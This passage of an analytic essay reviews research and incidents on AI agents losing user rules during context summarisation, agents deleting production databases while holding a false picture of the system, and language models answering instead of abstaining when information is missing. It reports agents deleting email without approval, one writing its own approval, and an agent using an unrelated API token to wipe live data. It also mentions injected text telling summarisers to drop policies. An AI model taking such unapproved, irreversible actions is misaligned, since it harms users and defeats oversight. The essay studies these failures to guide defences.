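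Wang and colleagues study how summarising affects side constraints, which are instructions about how an agent may do a task that stay in force over later steps. If a summary leaves out the task, the agent stops or does something obviously irrelevant, but if it leaves out a side constraint, the agent can carry on smoothly because its goal is the same and only the acceptable actions differ. Salle and colleagues suspect that this is why summaries drop rules first. The model writing the summary prioritises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. For example, an agent sorting email needs a record of which messages it has already covered, but it can get through the rest without the instruction to wait for approval.

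The wording of the summary prompt is only part of the problem. Anthropic's documented prompt covers the state of the work, next steps and learnings, but doesn't mention rules. The prompt that OpenClaw uses, called Pi, includes a section for the user's constraints and preferences, so if Yue's account is right, the agent lost her instruction despite an explicit request to keep it. The Pi template also allows the model to write "(none)" in that section. If the model does so by mistake, the agent is left with a false statement that the user set no rules, which is probably worse than a summary that doesn't mention rules at all.

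According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model remembers only what is written to files in its workspace, so an instruction typed into the chat can be lost until someone saves it. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Later compactions won't remove that rule from the file.

### The same task in a test mailbox

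Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident. They built a mailbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron, and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights, and used OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens and compaction began at 100,000, so a summary replaced the agent's history partway through. The script then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

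The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotions and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

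These 100 sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers took 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases. The 25 sessions that kept the rule come from only five summaries. The researchers also had no comparison group that reached the same point in the mailbox with its history intact, so some of the increase could come from the agent being further into the job.

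*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) makes that kind of comparison on shorter tasks. In a typical task, a company rule forbids email to outside addresses, the agent does some unrelated work, and the user then asks it to email an outside lawyer. GLM-5.1, one of the models tested, never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen replaced the history with a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the session, causes the violations.

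Across nine tasks and seven models, Chen found no violations when agents had the full history and a 30% violation rate after it was summarised. An independent model judged which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary omitted it, almost the same rate as in the test mailbox, and in no cases where the summary kept it.

Chen also had some models act on summaries written by other models. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell.

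| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM appears to follow the rule fairly reliably when it works from its own summaries, but breaks it about half the time when it works from another model's. Chen attributes the failure to the summariser rather than the agent. The first row suggests that the agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both read DeepSeek's summaries. Still, a company that tests its agent with one summariser and then switches to a cheaper one can't rely on the earlier result.

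### Why restating the rule was not enough

In a further 100 sessions, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. Violations fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the delete tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Repeating the rule doesn't fix the rest of the summary. If the summary describes the job as deleting spam, the agent has a goal that conflicts with the rule. The rule also depends on whether the user has given approval, and the agent can no longer check the full conversation, which would show that none was given. Both explanations fit the failures, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

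Even with a small error rate, the chance of at least one violation also grows over a long session. In separate multiple-choice tests, gpt-oss-120b picked the permitted option 93.5% to 99.7% of the time when the rule came directly after the summary. If an agent complies 99% of the time and has 14 independent chances to delete something in a session, it will break the rule at least once in about 13% of sessions. This may be why Chen, whose tasks end in a single action, saw no violations when the rule was restored. Chen's rules were also simpler to apply, because a ban on outside email doesn't depend on anything the user said later.

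### How many rules survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long records of chats, tool use and web research, and checked which ones survived a single compaction. On average, 17% survived across eight set-ups. Two of these set-ups shorten the text without asking a language model for a summary, and they kept almost nothing. Results for the other six varied widely. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions and 6.7% in chats. The chats were an especially harsh test because the researchers had stitched each one together from over a hundred separate conversations. But requirements were also lost from real GitHub issues. Of 126 that programmers had written, no set-up kept more than 28.6%.

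Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarisation. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules from the start of the session, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Calling a rule important helped, as did repeating it, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Yue's experience with the toy inbox is consistent with the results on session length. The better set-ups kept around 90% of the rules when sessions were only 10,000 tokens long, so weeks of success on short jobs are very weak evidence that an agent will keep its rules during a long one.

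However, retention doesn't measure danger, because some of the 15 rules, such as using metric units and replying in bullet points, have little to do with safety. Another rule tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before it acts, and an agent that forgets this will just ask more often. The unsafe errors come from losing prohibitions, which seem to be among the easier things to lose.

Salle and colleagues show this with 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in the other study. In Salle's study, the instructions were part of the work at hand rather than inserted into unrelated text, the models were different, and the judge counted a rule as kept if the summary clearly implied it. But the losses were very uneven. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of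 those about how to work, and 36.8% of those that put something off limits.

### Why benchmark scores stay the same

Salle and colleagues explain why developers' usual tests wouldn't reveal that an agent was forgetting a third of the prohibitions it received. They ran four models from early 2026 on three benchmarks of long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch or reproducing a research paper, and forced compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 went through an average of 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely used enough text to trigger compaction.

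The program-building benchmark states three rules at the start: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The models were prompted to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth, because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. These pooled figures probably overstate how fast any one model loses rules, because most of the late summaries come from the GPT models, which dropped more from the start. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80% of its summaries.

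Scores hold up after compaction because the goal of such a benchmark never changes and the agent's work is saved on disk. The agent can open its files and see what it has built and what is missing. It can't recover a rule this way, because the finished part of a program doesn't show that the internet was off limits. The score depends on whether the program works, so an agent that forgot all three rules but happened not to break them gets the same marks as one that remembered them.

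The agents that broke the rules in Salle and colleagues' experiment started before their first compaction, while the rules were still in their context, so forgetting the rules did not cause the cheating. The researchers suggest that cheating could instead cause the rules to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary. Their experiment establishes that the rules disappear, but the evidence that this changes behaviour comes from Wang and colleagues and from Chen.

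Ordinary safety tests would also miss much of the problem if they only tried obviously harmful requests. Chen compared company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, with norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points and violations of trained norms by 6. A model can follow the trained norms without a reminder in its context, but the context is its only source for the company rules.

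### Keeping rules out of the summary

With some forms of compaction, the agent can see that something was removed. Salle and colleagues tested one that keeps the name of the tool and the agent's request but replaces old results with the notice "[Old tool result content cleared]". An agent that needs a result can then run the tool again, whereas a summary that omits a rule contains no such notice. Scores on the paper-reproduction benchmark stayed close to those with ordinary summaries. In another variant, the software saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location. This didn't raise scores either, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. The researchers report only task scores for this variant, so it is unclear whether agents would use such a file to look up forgotten rules.

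Wang and colleagues propose keeping rules separate from the summary. A small language model, the constraint extractor, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the software attaches to the summary after every compaction. The extractor kept between 90% and 95% of the rules in the three kinds of session. Compliance on questions with two options, where guessing would score 50%, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Adding a sentence to the summary prompt that asked for every lasting rule helped much less. In the chats, it raised retention to 37.6% at best, compared with 90.3% for the extractor.

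It is less clear that the extractor would have prevented the deletion of Yue's email. Its instructions are to select rules that would still apply if the user moved on to something unrelated, and to discard doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" could easily count as part of a single task, so the extractor might have discarded it. The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, the type most likely to prevent harm, and missed about 12% of them. The inbox experiment didn't include the extractor.

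Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies the rule word for word into the context after each compaction. It brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a smaller test with three models, agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of the permitted actions. Pinning also protects against attackers who insert text into the agent's context telling the summariser to leave out policy notices. Without pinning, the most effective wording for each of three models led to violations in 65% to 100% of cases. But a forged operator message cancelling the pinned rules still worked 17% of the time, and labelling the rules as the operator's own only reduced this to 10%.

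Both methods still rely on the agent to obey the rule after reading it. In the test mailbox, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it. If the software had held each deletion until the user approved it through a separate channel, it would have stopped all 30 violations, whatever the summary left out. CaMeL runs the same kind of check before an action. The check works well for deletions and payments, because a designer can guess in advance that users will want to approve them. It is harder to build for a rule that a user makes up during a conversation.

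## Production databases deleted by agents with a false picture of the system

Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction. In February and April 2026, two other agents deleted live company databases because they were wrong about the system they were changing. A fact an agent lacks may be unavailable, meaning that nothing the agent could do would reveal it, or unsought, meaning that the agent could have looked it up and didn't. Letting an agent observe more helps with unavailable facts but does little if the agent doesn't look.

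### A file left on an old computer

Alexey Grigorev manages DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, on 26 February.

The agent used Terraform, a program that creates, changes or deletes cloud resources until they match a written list of the databases, networks and servers the user wants. Terraform needs a record of which real resource belongs to which item on the list, and HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that the state file holds this record. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the file is stored on the user's own computer by default, though the company recommends shared storage. Terraform compares the file with the real system before each operation,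 but this only updates the entries already in the file. If there is no file, Terraform treats everything on the list as still to be built.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the file on the old one. At about 10 pm he let the agent run Terraform, and saw it creating a long list of resources that already existed. When he asked why, the agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of them. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already built some duplicates.

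Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. The agent then said it couldn't finish the clean-up as planned and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the current state file. It said this would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the course database, the network and the servers.

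| State file in use | What it listed | Command | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Build | Created duplicates |
| New file from that run | The duplicates | Destroy, as Grigorev understood it | Would have removed the duplicates |
| Old file from the archive | The live platform | Destroy, as it actually ran | Removed the live platform |

The missing file alone did little damage, because the unwanted duplicates cost some money but could be deleted. The old file was wrong only for this task. It accurately described the live platform, and "destroy" could not have reached the platform without it. Terraform therefore did far more harm with the added information from the old file, because the agent chose the command as if the file still listed the duplicates.

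The agent could have avoided that mistake. It had unpacked the archive itself and could have listed the file's contents before destroying them. Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that step.

Several human decisions turned the mix-up into a serious data loss. Grigorev had put both projects into one Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised him to keep them separate. If he had taken the advice, the new site's state file would not have listed the course platform. He let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them, and he relied on automatic backups that disappeared with the database. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. Grigorev says the incident was his fault.

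A request for approval might not have saved the database. Grigorev read the agent's proposal and agreed with it because he had the same false picture of the system. If the agent had asked whether to destroy the resources Terraform had just created, he would presumably have said yes. He would have been much less likely to approve a request that listed those resources and included the course database.

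### A deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), its founder, Jer Crane, reports that on 24 April the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

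To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, one request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had lost three months of reservations. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway later recovered the data.

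Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quotes the documentation for the delete command, which warns that the deletion is permanent. The token gave access to the whole API, so the agent could presumably also have looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Reading the documentation and looking up the environment would have taken seconds, so the threshold c/L was tiny and even a slight doubt should have prompted the agent to check.

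People make this mistake too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes describes using the same command to mistakenly delete the one with the production data, eleven days before the PocketOS accident.

However, the agent did see the token, which it didn't need to see. If the file containing it had been out of reach, the agent would have had only its mismatched credentials and would probably have had to stop or ask. A narrower view would therefore have prevented the harm at PocketOS, even though the agent also failed to look at things that mattered.

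### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane describes this reply as the agent "on the record".

The reply, like the account Yue's agent gave of its own mistake, is better read as generated text than as a report of the agent's reasoning, because the model has no separate record of what led to the earlier action. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the tone to the obsequiousness of such models. The guess about staging may well have caused the deletion, but an agent that never considered scope could have written the same reply. A log of the agent's commands is better evidence, because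 if it contains no lookup before the deletion, the agent didn't check.

In the confession, the agent also quotes a rule against destructive commands that it says it violated. As quoted, the rule covers commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and does not mention storage volumes. Unlike Yue's agent, which may have forgotten its rule, this agent apparently still had its rules, but it is unclear whether it ignored the git rule or never applied it to storage volumes.

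Other reports also describe agents confusing test systems with live ones. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed at production and the tool didn't check for this. We can't estimate how often this happens from accidents that make the news.

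### How often agents act without looking

In *ACCORD* (June 2026), Jiang, Qian and colleagues tried to count such failures. They took 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For each run they asked whether the agent had the information it needed when it acted.

| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
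| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| Agent had the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

In one AppWorld task, the user wants a payment card deleted from every app. The agent deletes it from one and never checks the others for it, although it could have. The result is an unfinished task rather than a disaster.

The AppWorld counts are more informative than the ALFWorld ones. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each AppWorld run and picked the main cause. A simple script sorted the ALFWorld runs. It put a run in the first row whenever the agent never saw the object it was looking for, even if the agent searched until time ran out, so that row includes failed searches, which are different from acting too soon. With only 30 runs, the AppWorld share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 55%. All of these are shares of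 failures, not of all tasks.

Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that reviews every action that would change something. It searches the history for relevant facts, makes read-only checks for missing ones, and approves or rejects the action. They also added a short prompt telling the main agent to explore and to inspect real content instead of guessing. On the harder AppWorld tasks, completion rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. The prompt alone brought it to 60.4%, which suggests that the main agent could have found much of the missing information but hadn't looked for it.

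When the prompt only asked the agent to survey the environment at the start, completion on the easier tasks fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues think the useful facts were buried many steps back by the time the agent needed them. Grigorev's agent may have had the same problem, since the swap of state files was already in its history.

The checker would need changes before it could guard a production database. It is instructed to approve an action when it can't determine whether the action is correct, and the action runs anyway after a set number of rejections. Those defaults let a benchmark run continue, but the checker should block an irreversible deletion unless it can determine that the deletion is correct.

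### Planning on assumptions

An agent with incomplete information can still choose what to do next. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares planners that use only what they have observed with planners that fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. In the main test, an agent must reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. The figures are averages over 100 problems in which the agent got no hints about the layout.

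| Model | Failed attempts, assuming | Failed attempts, observed facts only | Model calls, assuming | Model calls, observed facts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.10 | 0.03 | 4.09 | 4.23 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.69 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.61 | 0.00 | 3.61 | 4.45 |

Both kinds of planner solved 99% or 100% of the problems. They started with the same partial view, so the difference in failed attempts comes from how they handled that view. The cautious planners moved into an unexplored room, looked around and planned again, which added less than one model call per problem.

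Assumptions helped more when the researchers supplied accurate statistics, such as that one room lies east of another 86% of the time. The assuming planners then needed only about 2.5 calls, but still failed about 1.5 times per problem. In a related set-up, where the model writes a formal description of the building and separate software plans the route, the models treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini sometimes added back a connection it had already seen was absent. On household tasks in this set-up, though, the cautious versions failed more often than the assuming ones, slightly with DeepSeek and considerably with Qwen.

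If an agent in these simulators tries to walk through a wall, the simulator rejects the move and nothing changes, but Railway's API accepted the deletion. The nearest equivalent in the study is a move that succeeds but leads to a different room from the one in the plan. This happened in about 20% of the rounds planned on assumptions, and nearly all of those rounds ended in a rejected move soon afterwards. A production system may not provide that correction. Huang and colleagues recommend planning on assumptions only where mistakes are easy to reverse. This seems right, but they have not tested it outside their two simulated worlds.

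### What follows for deliberate restriction

Nobody deliberately hid information from the agents at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, so neither accident shows that a security design like CaMeL would cause similar damage. They do show how an agent, or the person supervising it, can act irreversibly on a wrong belief without noticing that information is missing. If a designer blocks access to documentation or production records, an agent that would have checked them no longer can, though one that never checks is no worse off. The planning study is more encouraging, because its cautious planners did well with a partial view when instructed not to fill in the missing parts.

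### Would permissions and backups have been enough?

One reply is that preventing these deletions shouldn't depend on what the agent sees. Crane argues that a system prompt is only advice and that the infrastructure has to enforce the limits. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), Abdelwahab reports that Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when users made them in its dashboard, but not when they came through the API. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions. Grigorev switched on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control.

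The reply is mostly right about these two accidents. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have reduced it to a nuisance. Such measures work whether the agent lacked a fact, overlooked it or never looked for it. They also protect against mistaken deletions by people, such as the customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier.

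Backups and narrow tokens depend on someone other than the agent having an accurate picture of the system. Grigorev thought his backups would survive, and Crane thought his token was narrow. Crane says Railway had no narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes trying to create a token and seeing no warning about its powers and no option to restrict them. Backups also can't undo an email or a payment, and they restore only what they contain.

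Permissions are harder to set when the agent's job includes deleting things. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, which is safe but gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. To let it clean up the duplicates on its own, he would have had to grant it permission to delete only those resources. That would have required a correct list of the duplicates, which he had asked the agent to produce.

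## Questions with the context removed: do language models become less confident?

The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS might have checked before deleting anything if they had been less sure of what they were deleting, but nobody can now determine how sure they were. Question tests allow a cleaner measurement, because a researcher can remove a known part of the information needed to answer and see whether the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

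### Shortening the passage

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 400 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a short passage contains each answer. Van Buuren gave the model the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or no passage, and sampled ten answers of one to three words at each length.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Van Buuren summarised each set of answers in two ways, where pₖ is the share of them that give answer k:

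sampling confidence: c = the largest pₖ

entropy: H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

One question asks for the theme of Super Bowl 50, which was "golden anniversary". With the passage the model always said so, which gives c = 1 and H = 0. Without the passage, five sample answers included "Celebration of Champions" twice and three other wrong answers once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so c = 0.4 and

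H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.33

Sampling confidence (c) depends only on how often the most common answer appears, while entropy (H) also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If ten answers split evenly between two candidates, c is 0.5 and H is 0.69. If five agree and the other five all differ from one another, c is still 0.5 but H is 1.50.

Van Buuren looked separately at 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage. The model got all of these right with the full passage. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.05, while sampling confidence fell to 0.52, only about half as far as it should have.

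Entropy rose steadily as the passage got shorter and tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than sampling confidence did. This is partly because van Buuren included a question in this group only if its answers varied without the passage. Across all 400 questions, which are a fairer test, entropy was still the better warning sign, but both measures were weak. Entropy explained about 24% of the variation in accuracy at each shortened length, and sampling confidence explained 19% to 21%.

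Some of the excess confidence may come from the set-up. Van Buuren sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. A model that would otherwise pick one of two one-word answers 70% of the time picks it 77% of the time at this setting. A three-word limit also leaves little room to express doubt. Van Buuren tested only one small model, from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

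### Wrong answers that never vary

Another question is what AFC stands for. The passage is about American football, so the right answer is "American Football Conference". Without the passage, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation". Van Buuren calls cases like this biased, meaning that the model is right with the passage but gives the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. Of the 400 questions, 41 (about 10%) were biased.

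Neither sampling confidence nor entropy can detect these errors, because confidence is 1 and entropy is 0, as they are when the model has memorised the right answer. The model had memorised the right answer on 54 questions. Across the two groups, it was consistent on 95 questions and right on 57% of them. Software that let an agent proceed whenever all its answers agreed would let it proceed on all 95.

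Taking more samples wouldn't help, because every sample starts from the same incomplete information. An agent that sees only half of an access log could conclude in ten out of ten samples that a storage volume is unused. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, and that variation only sometimes reflects how much evidence is missing.

### A medical test with the right answer removed

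Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked models to state their confidence and gave them an explicit way to decline. They replaced the correct option in each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table gives percentages of all 500 questions.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong, with stated confidence above 80% |
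| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6 | 82.8 |

Every model declined to answer less than 40% of the time. GPT-5 declined half as often as GPT-4o, but it would probably be safer in a system that referred low-confidence answers to a doctor. About 23% of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's.

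The test is weaker evidence about how models handle missing information than it looks, because it removed the correct answer from the options but left the case description intact. A doctor who knew the answer would object that it wasn't listed, not that the case lacked information. Some models may have simply picked the closest remaining option.

The same study also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence hardly changed, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues count as a failure to account for uncertainty. But nothing was missing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to become less confident.

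### Reasoning models and missing context

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ran a much broader test, with 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much medicine to give a dog when the dose is prescribed in milligrams per kilogram but her weight is missing. For some maths and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information.

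Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. These abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and did worse even on maths and science, the main focus of their training. They often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

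With more room to reason, one of the models, s1.1, became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer. Results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, so the pattern may not hold for every model. *PhantomBench (2026)*, a later benchmark built on concepts that don't exist, notes that newer studies also find that reasoning training reduces abstention.

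To find where in training the problem arises, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models with a published copy from each training stage. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses. It got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suspect that the training examples include few questions of this kind. This exception matters most for agents with restricted views, because a model can learn to admit that nobody knows something without learning to notice that its own input is incomplete.

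These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The scoring also relied on a small language model as judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to support the overall comparison but not small differences between models.

### Are newer models better?

The clearest trend comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, in which models answer from memory. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best score was 33 in the spring of 2026 and is now 67, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

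Subtracting the net score from the percentage right gives the percentage wrong. The table shows the result for three leading models of 2026. The first two are from earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboards.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all it did not get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
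| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

Wrong answers fell by two-thirds, mostly because the models knew more. The models declined only slightly more questions, although they had less reason to decline. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on most of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most scores, so easier questions don't explain the progress.

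Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does far better on the last column's measure, at 4%, so a model can evidently learn to decline when it doesn't know. But the measure can make weak models look better than they are. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, scores 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

So the problem is shrinking for facts that a model has to recall. It is less clear that the problem is shrinking for missing context, because an agent can't use general knowledge to work out, for example, whether a particular company has a second data centre.

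The most recent test of that kind is a small pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026). Each question had three parts, and the model received reference material that covered only some of them. For example, the material might include the facts that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge pays for. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say what the material didn't cover, the figure fell to zero.

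This suggests that the model could recognise the gaps all along and was filling them by default. That failure is fairly mild, since nobody had told the model not to use its own knowledge. The remaining errors were harder to spot. Even with the added sentence, the model sometimes turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no". When Mohammadi had a stronger model do the scoring, it found that Haiku had added or strengthened a claim in 17% of the parts that the material did cover. An agent that drops qualifiers like this can turn "no activity in this data centre" into "no activity".

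### Why models answer anyway

One cause is the way developers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs w and declining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right gains by answering whenever

p > w/(1 + w)

Many tests and training rewards score a wrong answer as zero, the same as no answer. Then w = 0, and guessing is worthwhile however unlikely the guess is to be right. Artificial Analysis sets w = 1, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. For deleting the storage volume, w = 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%. The fall in abstention during Tülu 3's last training stage fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

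In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior (2026)*, Google's Gemma 27B declined to answer more often when it was less confident. But without instructions about when to decline, it kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a task in which a mistake does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It is reasonable for a quiz but far too low for work on a production database.

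Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a cause inside the network. Just before a model responds, it scores every possible next word. They compared the highest score among words that would begin an answer with the highest among those that would begin a reply like "I don't know". The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all ten models and on all three datasets they tested. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

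They traced this to a small set of components in each model. The components that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that used these components as input was right about whether to answer or decline 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores were. The models therefore contained usable information about the gaps in their knowledge, but their responses didn't reflect it. All ten models were fairly small, so it is unclear whether the largest ones work the same way.

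Van Buuren offers a different explanation, that a model fills a gap with whatever is typical. He compares this with a survey in which some people's weights are missing. A careless analyst fills in the average for each, so none of those people counts as obese and the survey understates obesity. A careful analyst fills the gaps several times with different plausible values, and the spread of results shows how much the missing data matters. The model behaves like the careless analyst when it expands AFC the same way every time.

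Filling a gap with the typical value often works, which may be why models still do it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the large models of the time tended to answer wrongly rather than abstain when their source text was insufficient. But the models tested still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, and they would have lost those answers by declining every question. For an agent, though, typical values are least reliable in unusual cases, like the one old volume that still holds the payroll.

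### Confidence at the moment of action

Better calibration on questions would help an agent only if its actions followed its stated beliefs. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested beliefs and actions together in a variant of chess. Either player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece holds it. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the enemy's royal piece was.

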